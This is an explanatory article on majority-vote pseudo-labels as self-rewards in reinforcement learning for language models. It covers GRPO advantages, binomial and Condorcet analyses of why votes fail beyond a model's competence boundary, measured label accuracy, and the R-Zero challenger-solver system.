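# Why Majority-Vote Labels Fail on Questions Too Hard for the Model, and What Happens When Agreement Is Rewarded

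## How a model labels its own questions and rewards itself

Majority-vote pseudo-labelling trains a language model on questions that have no answer key. The model answers the same question many times, a program counts the final answers, and the most frequent one is treated as correct. Training then rewards the responses that ended in that answer. Researchers have used the method mostly on mathematics, where the final answer is a number or a short expression and a program can easily tell whether two answers match. The method can raise scores a great deal when the model's most frequent answer is correct, but it rewards an error when that answer is wrong.

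### Learning from answers that a program can check

The method is a variant of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number (the reward), and is adjusted slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is "verifiable" if it comes from a mechanical check, such as comparing an answer with the correct one, rather than from a person's opinion.

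*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained a base model on mathematics problems with known answers. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could extract it and compare it with the answer key. The model produced 16 responses to each question. DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers and adherence to the required format, but did not grade the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

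Each of those 16 responses is a *rollout*, a complete response sampled from the model that ends in a final answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two rollouts for the same question can differ in their reasoning and final answers. In *final-answer extraction*, a program takes the answer from the text and discards the rest. The *ground-truth label* is the correct answer, known from a source outside the model. A *pseudo-label* is an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct. In this literature, *majority vote* means choosing the most frequent final answer among the rollouts. An answer can win with less than half the votes, such as three out of eight, if no other answer has more.

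Two measures of accuracy recur throughout. Pass@1 is the chance that a single rollout is correct, which researchers estimate by sampling several rollouts and taking the share that are right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If each rollout for some question is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A question with a pass@1 of 0.15 therefore has a pass@16 of about 0.93. At least one of the 16 attempts is almost always correct, but the majority vote may well pick a wrong answer.

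All of this requires an answer key, which is expensive to produce. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the dependence on problems with accessible correct answers among the main limitations of verifiable rewards. Someone has to write the problems, solve them and check the solutions, and as models improve the problems must get harder, which makes each one more expensive. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ambitious reason to train without a key, arguing that superhuman performance will eventually require training on questions to which people do not know the answer either. But these are presumably also the questions on which the model's most common answer is least reliable, which is a problem for a method based on voting.

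### From image labels to an online reward

Pseudo-labels, which a model assigns to its own training data, were used in image classification before they were used to train language models. A researcher often has a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. The classifier labels the rest itself, and the pictures it is most confident about go into the next round of training as if a person had labelled them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) traces this practice to work from 2013, and a related idea, training a classifier to be less uncertain, to 2004.

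If a classifier that trains on its own labels mistakes wolves for dogs, it will add wolves labelled "dog" to its training set. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed that naive pseudo-labelling overfits to its own incorrect labels, an effect known as confirmation bias. One of their two remedies was to keep a minimum number of human-labelled pictures in every training batch. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) adds that requiring the same prediction on altered copies of a picture can entrench the bias if the prediction is wrong. Both problems carry over to language models, but a model training without an answer key has no human-labelled examples to mix in.

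Voting was introduced separately, as a way to get better answers from a model that had already been trained. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning 40 times per question and took the most common final answer. On the GSM8K set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single response generated by choosing the most probable token at each step. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than mistaken ones do. The weakest of their four models, UL2-20B, gained less, rising from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems.

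In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 responses per question from a model, kept those that ended in the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. GSM8K accuracy, measured with majority voting both before and after training, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They noted that the most common answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", and relied on the observation that when it was wrong, few responses tended to share it, so it contributed few training examples.

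In the spring of 2025, two groups used the majority vote as an online reward, which a program recomputes throughout training from the model's latest rollouts. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a form of *test-time training* in which the model trains on the unlabelled test questions before answering them. It raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model of about 7 billion parameters, but the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A month later, Shafayat and colleagues published a nearly identical method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), and applied it to ordinary training sets as well as test questions. SRT at first performed about as well as training on real answers, but accuracy later collapsed in some of the longer runs.

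The online version differs from the earlier fine-tuning in two ways. Fine-tuning on voted answers typically used labels from one fixed model for one or a few rounds, whereas here every update changes the model that produces the next votes. Reinforcement learning also makes the responses that lost the vote less probable, while fine-tuning only discarded them.

### One training step

A step of SRT runs as follows, and a step of TTRL differs only in details.

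1. A program draws a small batch of questions (16 in most of the SRT experiments), and the current model produces a group of rollouts for each, 32 in this case.
2. The program extracts the final answer from every rollout. Some rollouts contain no readable answer, and these take no part in the vote. If none of a question's rollouts has one, the question drops out of the step.
3. The program counts the answers and makes the most frequent one the pseudo-label.
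4. Each rollout whose answer matches the pseudo-label receives a reward of 1, and each of the others receives 0. This is the *self-consistency reward*.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less so. The next step starts from the adjusted model.

Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for the vote but trained on only 32 of them, which saves computation while keeping all 64 votes. Only step 4 differs from ordinary training with an answer key, where a program would compare the answers with the ground-truth label instead.

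The algorithm in step 5 is usually GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In its original form a separate learned model scored the responses, but the method accepts any source of rewards. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how a rollout did compared with the other rollouts for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

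Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a positive advantage makes every step of the response more probable, correct or not, and a negative advantage makes every step less probable.

In an invented example, a model produces eight rollouts for one question. Three end in 72, two in 68, and one each in 70, 75 and 80. The most common answer, 72, becomes the label, so the three rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, for a mean of 0.375. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. The three matching rollouts each get an advantage of $(1 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx +1.29$, and the other five each get $(0 - 0.375)/0.484 \approx -0.77$.

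Nowhere in that calculation does the correct answer appear. If it is 72, the vote has given the model exactly the training that a key would have given. If it is 68, the numbers that reach the model are still +1.29 and −0.77, but now they strengthen a mistake and suppress the two rollouts that got the question right:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from a key, if 72 is correct | Advantage from a key, if 68 is correct |
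|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 68 | 2 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 70, 75, 80 | 1 each | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The example also shows how label accuracy differs from reward accuracy. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that receive the reward the ground-truth label would have given them. If 68 is correct, the label is wrong, and so are the rewards for the three rollouts with the answer 72 and the two with the answer 68. The other three rollouts match neither answer, so their reward of 0 is correct. Zuo and colleagues start from such correct rewards to explain why training can work despite bad labels.

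Dividing by the standard deviation gives rollouts a larger advantage when their answer wins with fewer votes. If a share $s$ of the group agrees with the winner, each of those rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, which grows as $s$ shrinks. In a group of eight, each rollout that gave the winning answer gets +0.38 if the answer has seven votes and +1.73 if it has two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in general, advantages are larger where nearly all responses to a question are correct or nearly all are incorrect. A large advantage for a rare success is arguably welcome when responses are graded against an answer key, since the model has found something it seldom finds, but under voting the large advantage goes to whichever answer got the most votes in a badly split group. A unanimous group produces no advantage, because every reward equals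 the mean.

SRT used a different algorithm, RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group and skips the division. The eight rollouts would then get either +0.71 or −0.43. These values differ in size from the earlier ones but have the same signs, and they still don't depend on whether the majority answer is correct.

### Rewards from certainty

Agreement between rollouts is one of two kinds of signal that a model can supply about its own answers. The other is a *certainty-based reward*, which a program computes from the model's token probabilities. One common version, which He and colleagues list together with several relatives, is the negative of the average token entropy:

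$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $y$ is a response of $|y|$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, given the question and the response so far. Entropy $H$ measures how spread out that distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each. The reward is therefore highest, at zero, when one token has all the probability at every step of the response.

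A certainty-based reward needs no vote and no extracted answer. It can score a single rollout, and it applies to tasks such as essay writing, where no two responses end in the same final answer. It assumes that confident answers tend to be correct, much as voting assumes that answers on which rollouts agree tend to be correct. Both methods fail when the model is confidently wrong.

### The competence boundary

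Whether the majority-vote label for a question is correct depends on the model's *population majority*, the answer it would give most often if sampled without limit. On easy questions this is the correct answer. As questions get harder, the model gives the correct answer less often, and the difficulty at which it stops being the most frequent answer is the *competence boundary*. The boundary varies by model and can shift during training. Most experiments on voted rewards use open models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a competition problem too hard for one of these can be routine for a far larger model.

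Voting fails differently near the boundary and beyond it. Near the boundary, the leading answer is only slightly more likely than the next. Suppose the correct answer has 34% of the probability, one wrong answer has 31%, and the rest is scattered. A vote among eight rollouts could easily pick either answer, and another eight might well reverse the result. Beyond the boundary, a wrong answer leads. Suppose it has 45% and the correct answer has 15%. The vote is then stable but wrong, and more rollouts only make the wrong result more certain. A wrong answer with a narrow lead causes both problems. The question with the 45% wrong answer is the earlier one with a pass@16 of about 0.93, so the correct answer appears in nearly every group of 16 rollouts, but training usually lowers its probability.

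Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call the two errors *finite-rollout variation*, when the sampled winner differs from the population majority, and *population-majority bias*, when the population majority is itself incorrect. To see how much the first might matter, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sample 32 rollouts for each of 83 problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition. On some problems the rollouts were almost unanimous, and on others they split among many answers, so the winner could change on resampling.

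Population-majority bias is harder to detect than a split vote because wrong answers can agree with one another. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies systematic bias, in which the model repeatedly makes the same mistake, as one reason the correct answer is not always the most frequent on complex problems. If most rollouts misread a condition in the same way, they will agree as strongly as if they had read it correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that such an error is generally impossible to identify from the votes without an outside source of truth.

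## What probability theory says about a majority vote on a hard question

For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues calculated how population-majority bias and finite-rollout variation together determine the chance of a wrong label. They also calculated how quickly the error from finite-rollout variation shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

### Two possible answers

Suppose that each rollout is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the number of rollouts $m$ is odd, which rules out ties. If $p$ is above one half, the correct answer is the population majority. If $p$ is below one half, the wrong answer is. Wang and colleagues describe each question with three quantities:

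- $B$, the population-majority bias, is 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right.
- $V$, the finite-rollout variation, is the probability that the winner among $m$ rollouts differs from the population majority.
- $U$ is the probability that the label is wrong.

With two answers, these satisfy an exact equation:

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

When the population majority is right, $B = 0$ and the equation reduces to $U = V$, so the label is wrong only if the sample misses the population majority. When the population majority is wrong, as it is on a question beyond the boundary, $B = 1$ and $U = 1 - V$. Since there are only two possible answers, the label is then correct only if the sample happens to miss the population majority.

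The chance of a correct label follows from the binomial distribution, by adding up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the rollouts are correct:

$$1 - U = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\, p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{m-j}$$

| Chance that one rollout is correct | Label correct, 1 rollout | Label correct, 15 rollouts | Label correct, 65 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 79% | 95% |
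| 0.55 | 55% | 65% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 35% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 21% | 5% |

The table is symmetric around an accuracy of one half. With 65 rollouts, the majority label is correct 95% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, and wrong 95% of the time if the model is right only 40% of the time. At exactly one half, the label is equally likely to be right or wrong, however many rollouts the model produces.

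Wang and colleagues also bound the finite-rollout variation, using a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality:

$$V \le e^{-2m\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts $m$ grows, at a rate that depends on the square of the distance between $p$ and one half. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 10 rollouts when $p$ is 0.9, 150 when $p$ is 0.6 and 600 when $p$ is 0.55, so halving the distance quadruples the number of rollouts. The bound overestimates how many are needed, since an exact calculation shows that about 65 are enough when $p$ is 0.6.

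For a whole set of questions, let $\alpha$ be the share whose population majority is wrong. If $p$ is at least some distance $\gamma$ from one half on every question, the average label error differs from $\alpha$ by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. The error rate therefore approaches $\alpha$ as the number of rollouts grows. Neither more rollouts nor more questions of the same kind will lower $\alpha$ itself.

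Adding rollouts to the vote can raise or lower label accuracy, depending on the mix of questions. Suppose a model has $p = 0.6$ on 70% of the questions in a hypothetical set and $p = 0.4$ on the other 30%. Label accuracy is 54% with one rollout, 61% with 15 and 68% with 65, and it approaches 70% as more are added. If the proportions are swapped, so that the model is usually wrong on most of the questions, accuracy falls from 46% with one rollout to 39% with 15 and 32% with 65. In that case, a label from one random rollout is more likely to be correct than a label from a vote.

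In an experiment on the AMC problems, Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question. Label accuracy fluctuated less with more rollouts, as the bound predicts. They did not measure the population-majority bias separately, so the experiment supports only the part of the theory about sampling.

### More than two answers

Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can win a vote even if its probability is below one half. The result depends on the total probability of each answer, which *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) defines as the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. The paper proves that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the answer with the largest total. This answer may differ from the one in the model's single most probable response, because many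 individually unlikely responses can agree.

The threshold for the correct answer is now the probability of the most likely wrong answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which an answer that appears in only 20% of responses wins because the other 80% all differ from one another. In a less extreme case, where the correct answer has a probability of 20% and twenty wrong answers have 4% each, the correct answer wins more than 90% of the time with 64 rollouts.

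Now suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time, with the remaining 50% scattered across answers that each have a share below 5%. The correct answer wins the vote only about 13% of the time with 64 rollouts and about 1% of the time with 256. Pass@1 is still 0.20, so a model's accuracy on a question is not enough to predict whether voting will work. The result also depends on how often its wrong answers agree.

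*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a version of the exponential bound for any finite number of answers. If $A$ is the number of answers the model can give and $\Delta$ is the difference in probability between the most frequent answer and the next, then

$$V \le (A-1)\,e^{-m\Delta^2/2}.$$

With two answers, $\Delta$ is twice the distance from $p$ to one half, and the formula reduces to the one that Wang and colleagues use. A narrow lead again requires many rollouts. In the earlier example, where the correct answer has 34% and a rival has 31%, a vote of 64 rollouts picks the correct answer about 62% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 2,000 rollouts. Training runs use groups of a few dozen, so labels for such questions remain close to random.

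The exact equation for $U$ does not hold with more than two possible answers. When the population majority is wrong, a sample that disagrees with it may still give another wrong answer, so the label is wrong with probability at least $1 - V$. Scattered wrong answers therefore make the label slightly more likely to be wrong than the two-answer equation suggests. The limit is the same, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer tends to zero as the number of samples grows.

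### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury that decides between two verdicts by majority vote. He assumed that each juror has the same probability of being right, and that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. If that probability is greater than one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, approaching certainty. If it is less than one half, the same reasoning shows that a large jury is almost certainly wrong.

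List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality voting among any number of options, the rule that produces pseudo-labels. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one. In one of their examples, voters choose the correct option with probability 0.35 and the four wrong ones with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The correct option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. When three options have probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct one wins outright only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

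Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, are hard to satisfy together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses. If one juror errs, the evidence was probably misleading, so the others probably erred too. Conditioning on the shared evidence can restore independence, but each juror must then be more likely to be right than wrong given that particular evidence, which is not the case when the evidence is misleading.

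The same trade-off applies to rollouts. Across a whole benchmark they are far from independent, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. On a single question, with the model and its settings fixed, they are independent because the program samples each one separately. But competence then has to hold on each question, which good average accuracy does not guarantee.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a benchmark of two-answer questions. If $p$ is 0.6 on every question, the accuracy of voting approaches 100% as votes are added. If $p$ is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, it approaches 50%, which is worse than the 60% from a single rollout. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem with this kind of limit, in which a very large group is right as often as the evidence favours the truth, plus half of the cases in which the evidence is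 neutral. For pseudo-labels with no exact ties, that limit is $1 - \alpha$.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a wrong majority

The votes on a question don't show whether it lies beyond the boundary, so a training program can't use them to decide which questions to leave out. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) uses Condorcet's theorem to infer the competence of voters from the result of an election. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if a large electorate splits 60 to 40 between two options, each voter had a probability of being right of about 0.6 if the majority is correct, or about 0.4 if it is wrong.

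A short calculation shows why, for two answers that a model might give to some question, 72 and 68. Suppose 72 is correct and the model gives it with probability 0.8. The probability of any particular sequence of rollouts in which 72 appears $w$ times out of $m$ is

$$0.8^{\,w}\times 0.2^{\,m-w}.$$

Now suppose that 68 is correct and that the model, misled by the wording, still gives 72 with probability 0.8. The expression does not change. Any given set of votes has the same probability in both cases, so a rule that looks only at the votes must give the same answer in both, and it will be wrong in at least one. More votes make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but do not help decide between the two cases.

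For this reason, Wang and colleagues treat the share of rollouts that agree with the majority answer as a measure of stability. High agreement means another set of rollouts would probably produce the same label. Their training method addresses the variation that comes from using a finite number of rollouts and does not try to correct a wrong population majority.

The uncertainty is greater when there are many possible answers. Goodin and Estlund consider an election that splits 40:30:15:15. Either the winner is correct and the voters were right 40% of the time, or one of the losing options is correct and they were right at most 30% of the time. With a language model, the correct answer may not have received any votes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 responses from each of three models to the same 150 questions. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared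 among the responses in 43% of cases, and in the other 57% no response was correct.

Agreement can still be useful evidence. Goodin and Estlund point out that someone who already expects voters to be competent can reasonably trust a landslide more than a narrow win. Such a person can easily believe that voters are right 49.9% of the time instead of 50.1%, but would find it much harder to believe that they are right only 30% of the time instead of 70%. A researcher can justify a similar expectation about a model by checking its votes against an answer key on comparable questions.

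*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well agreement separates correct votes from incorrect ones. It uses AUROC, the chance that a correct vote shows more agreement than an incorrect one, where 0.5 means agreement carries no information and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, so agreement was useful on average, but many incorrect votes were more unanimous than many correct ones. These figures come from benchmarks with answer keys. On much harder questions, agreement could be less closely related to correctness, or even higher for incorrect votes, and someone without an answer key couldn't tell this from the votes alone.

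The argument applies to the votes of one model on one question, and additional information can weaken it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines the answers of several different models. The best weighting depends on each model's accuracy, which is normally measured against an answer key. The paper instead estimates accuracy from how the models' answers correlate over many questions, and its methods consistently outperformed majority voting in the evaluations it reports. This approach relies on differences between models, which a hundred rollouts from a single model, all subject to the same misreading, do not provide.

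A signal about the quality of individual responses could also help. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* considers an imaginary oracle that knows which responses are correct and gives them twice the weight of incorrect ones. With two possible answers, the weighted vote is right whenever more than a third of the responses are correct, while an ordinary vote needs more than half. Weighting by the model's own confidence could lower the threshold only to the extent that confidence is higher for correct responses, and would raise it on questions where the model is more confident in its mistake.

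### Dependence between rollouts and changes to the model

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption of independent sampling on votes that had come out wrong. For each question, they used other runs of the same model to estimate how often it gave each answer, then simulated new votes by drawing answers independently at those rates. If a fixed preference for certain answers explains the agreement among wrong rollouts, the simulated wrong votes should be about as unanimous as the real ones.

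The simulation reproduced almost all of the observed agreement on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond for five open-weight models, each with 32 rollouts per vote. This is good evidence for treating a wrong consensus as a stable preference plus independent sampling, at least in models of that kind. The simulation reproduced less of the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family: 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and only 59–78% on AIME, where answers are open-ended.

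The GPT-4.1 result is harder to interpret because the data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts. A prompt can change which answer a model is most likely to give, and when Zhang and colleagues let this vary from run to run, the simulation more than closed the gap on AIME. So the shortfall may reflect how the data were collected as much as the models.

If rollouts influence one another or share a source of error that varies between runs, finite-rollout variation may fall more slowly than the exponential bound implies, or level off above zero. The bound is also weak for questions with nearly tied answers, which real question sets usually include. With or without independent rollouts and a clear leader, repeated sampling from a distribution that favors a wrong answer gives no reason to expect the correct one to win.

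The calculation also assumes a fixed distribution of answers, but that distribution depends on both the model and how a program samples from it. Temperature, for example, controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that changing the temperature altered the accuracy that voting eventually reached, and that voting needed more samples to get there at higher temperatures. The same question can therefore fall on different sides of the competence boundary at different temperatures.

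Training changes the distribution at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore apply their analysis to one update at a time, holding fixed the model that produced the rollouts. The decomposition holds within each step, but $p$, $B$ and $V$ can all change between steps. A question whose label was wrong may gain a correct population majority, perhaps because the model learned something from other questions, or a question may lose a correct majority. Predicting these changes requires modeling the update as well as the vote.

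## How accurate majority-vote labels are as questions get harder

Label accuracy depends mainly on how many questions are too hard for the model, and counting those questions requires an answer key. Several groups have measured label accuracy by taking majority votes on questions with known answers and comparing the winning answers with the key. The clearest results come from models whose parameters stay fixed, because if the model is still training, a fall in label accuracy could come from harder questions or from the model getting worse.

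### Small majorities in fixed models

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) took 64 responses to each question in DAPO-MATH, a large set of mathematics problems, from two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base. They sorted the questions by how many responses gave the most common answer. For both models, that answer was correct more often when more responses agreed on it, and accuracy dropped sharply when few did. Their training method therefore gives less weight to questions with low agreement.

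Small majorities are common on the questions a model is unsure about. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports eight attempts by Qwen3-4B at each of 29,434 problems. No answer reached half of the votes on 9% of all the problems, and on 28% of the 9,218 problems where at most six attempts agreed. Part of this difference comes from the selection itself, because the same eight attempts were used to choose the 9,218 problems and to measure agreement on them. But the paper treats these problems, where the vote is weakest, as the ones worth learning from.

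Agreement also varies widely within a single benchmark, as it did on the AMC problems that Wang and colleagues used, so the benchmark's average is weak evidence about any one label. They measured label accuracy while the model was training, so their results do not describe a fixed model.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several benchmarks and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues sorted individual questions into five groups by how often a single response was correct. Majority voting beat a single response on easy questions, but made no difference or did harm on hard ones. This follows partly from how they defined difficulty, since the correct answer to a hard question gets few votes by definition. But it can still win if the wrong votes are spread across many different answers,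 so the result suggests that on hard questions they often aren't spread widely enough.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) counts the problems in a hard science benchmark on which a majority vote over 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than a single sample. For small models from two families, the vote was worse on most of the problems, and a pre-registered test on 151 held-out problems confirmed the rate. The count probably understates how often the majority is wrong, because it leaves out problems the model never answers correctly, where accuracy is zero with or without voting.

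On a mixture of easy and hard questions, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on 60% of a set of two-answer questions, and 45% of the time on the rest. Label accuracy is 69% with one rollout and 75% with five, because a few votes are enough to settle nearly all the easy questions. After that, accuracy on the easy questions can barely improve, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Overall accuracy drops to 68% with 65 rollouts and approaches 60% as more are added. A researcher who tried only one and five rollouts would conclude that more votes help. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported no known earlier study of how the number of model calls affects systems that combine many of them.

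### Correct answers that lose the vote

Yu and colleagues also found that pass@64 was far higher than the accuracy of the vote, so on many questions the model produced the correct answer, but only in a minority of its responses. Where the majority was very small, pass@64 also tended to be low, because the model often produced no correct response.

The gap between pass@k and majority-vote accuracy can grow with the number of rollouts. Pass@k never falls as k increases, while the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. On the earlier question, the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the correct answer 15% of the time. Going from one rollout to 64 raises pass@k from 15% to above 99%, but lowers the chance that the correct answer wins the vote from 15% to well under 1%.

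A model can have a high pass@k on a question it cannot solve. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 0.99. A numerical answer is harder to guess, but a response can still reach it through faulty reasoning. The gap between pass@k and majority-vote accuracy is therefore an upper limit on how much a better way of choosing among the same responses could improve accuracy.

### R-Zero

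Some systems use agreement to choose their questions as well as to label them. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) describes one that starts with a base model and no training data, not even questions. One copy of the model, the *challenger*, writes mathematics questions, and another, the *solver*, answers them. Each round has three stages.

1. The challenger trains while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the challenger receives a reward that depends on the share $s$ of answers that match the most frequent one:

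$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

2. The updated challenger writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each of them ten times, and a program keeps the questions on which between three and seven answers match the most frequent one, which becomes the label.
3. The solver trains on these questions with GRPO and a self-consistency reward.

The challenger's reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten do. A penalty lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

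For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 43% to about 49% after three rounds, then fell to 46.5% after the fourth. The labels deteriorated from the start. Taking GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions per round and found that label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a separate analysis with Google's Gemini as the annotator, accuracy started lower and fell further, for solvers of three sizes:

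| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 45.2% | 42.2% |

Both analyses show accuracy falling as questions get harder, but their results for the 4-billion-parameter model differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact levels are uncertain. Either annotator can be wrong, and a stronger model can also make mistakes on questions of this kind.

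Harder questions explain at least part of the drop in label accuracy. A solver saved after the first round and not trained further scored 59%, 53% and 47% on the questions from rounds one to three, so the questions must have become harder. The untrained base model's scores did not fall steadily (48%, 52.5% and 44%), but with 200 questions per round, differences of a few points could be chance. Voting still helped on these questions. In round one, the labels were 79% accurate, while the best score by any version of the solver on the same questions was 61%. In round three, the figures were 63% and 50.5%.

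Label accuracy in the table hardly varies with model size, although the largest solver has almost seven times as many parameters as the smallest. This is probably because each challenger adapts to its own solver, so every solver gets questions that are about equally hard for it. Label accuracy then reflects how hard the questions are for that solver more than how hard they are in general.

Using separate models to write and answer the questions also mattered. When one model did both, label accuracy fell from 63% in round one to 33% by round three. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident on questions it wrote.

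Wrong labels probably do not fully explain the eventual decline in scores, because the decline did not start at the same label accuracy for every solver. The smallest solver began to get worse after round one, when 71% of its labels were correct. The largest kept improving until round three, when fewer than half of its labels were correct.

### Why aiming for 50% agreement selects weak labels

Huang and colleagues base the 50% target on a theoretical result about how much a model can learn from a question. If a response earns the reward with probability $p$, the distance between the current solver $S_\phi$ and the best possible one $S^{*}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, satisfies

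$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S_\phi \,\|\, S^{*}) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly training preserves variety in the responses. The right-hand side is largest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With an answer key, $p$ is the solver's accuracy, and the result favours questions that it gets right half the time. In R-Zero, $p$ is the share of responses that match the majority. The bound then concerns how far training can move the solver towards its own most frequent answer, which may be wrong.

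The reward also treats questions on either side of the competence boundary alike. With two possible answers, a question the solver gets right 60% of the time and one it gets right 40% of the time produce equally divided votes, so they earn the challenger the same reward. The label is usually correct for the first question and usually wrong for the second. On open-ended questions, an answer with half the votes often wins easily, but the challenger's reward is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

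The filter then discards questions with only one or two matching answers, whose labels are the least reliable, and those with eight or more, whose labels are probably the most reliable, judging by the pattern in RESTRAIN. Dropping the high-agreement questions makes sense because GRPO learns nothing from a unanimous group, but it means the questions with the best labels mostly do not reach the solver.

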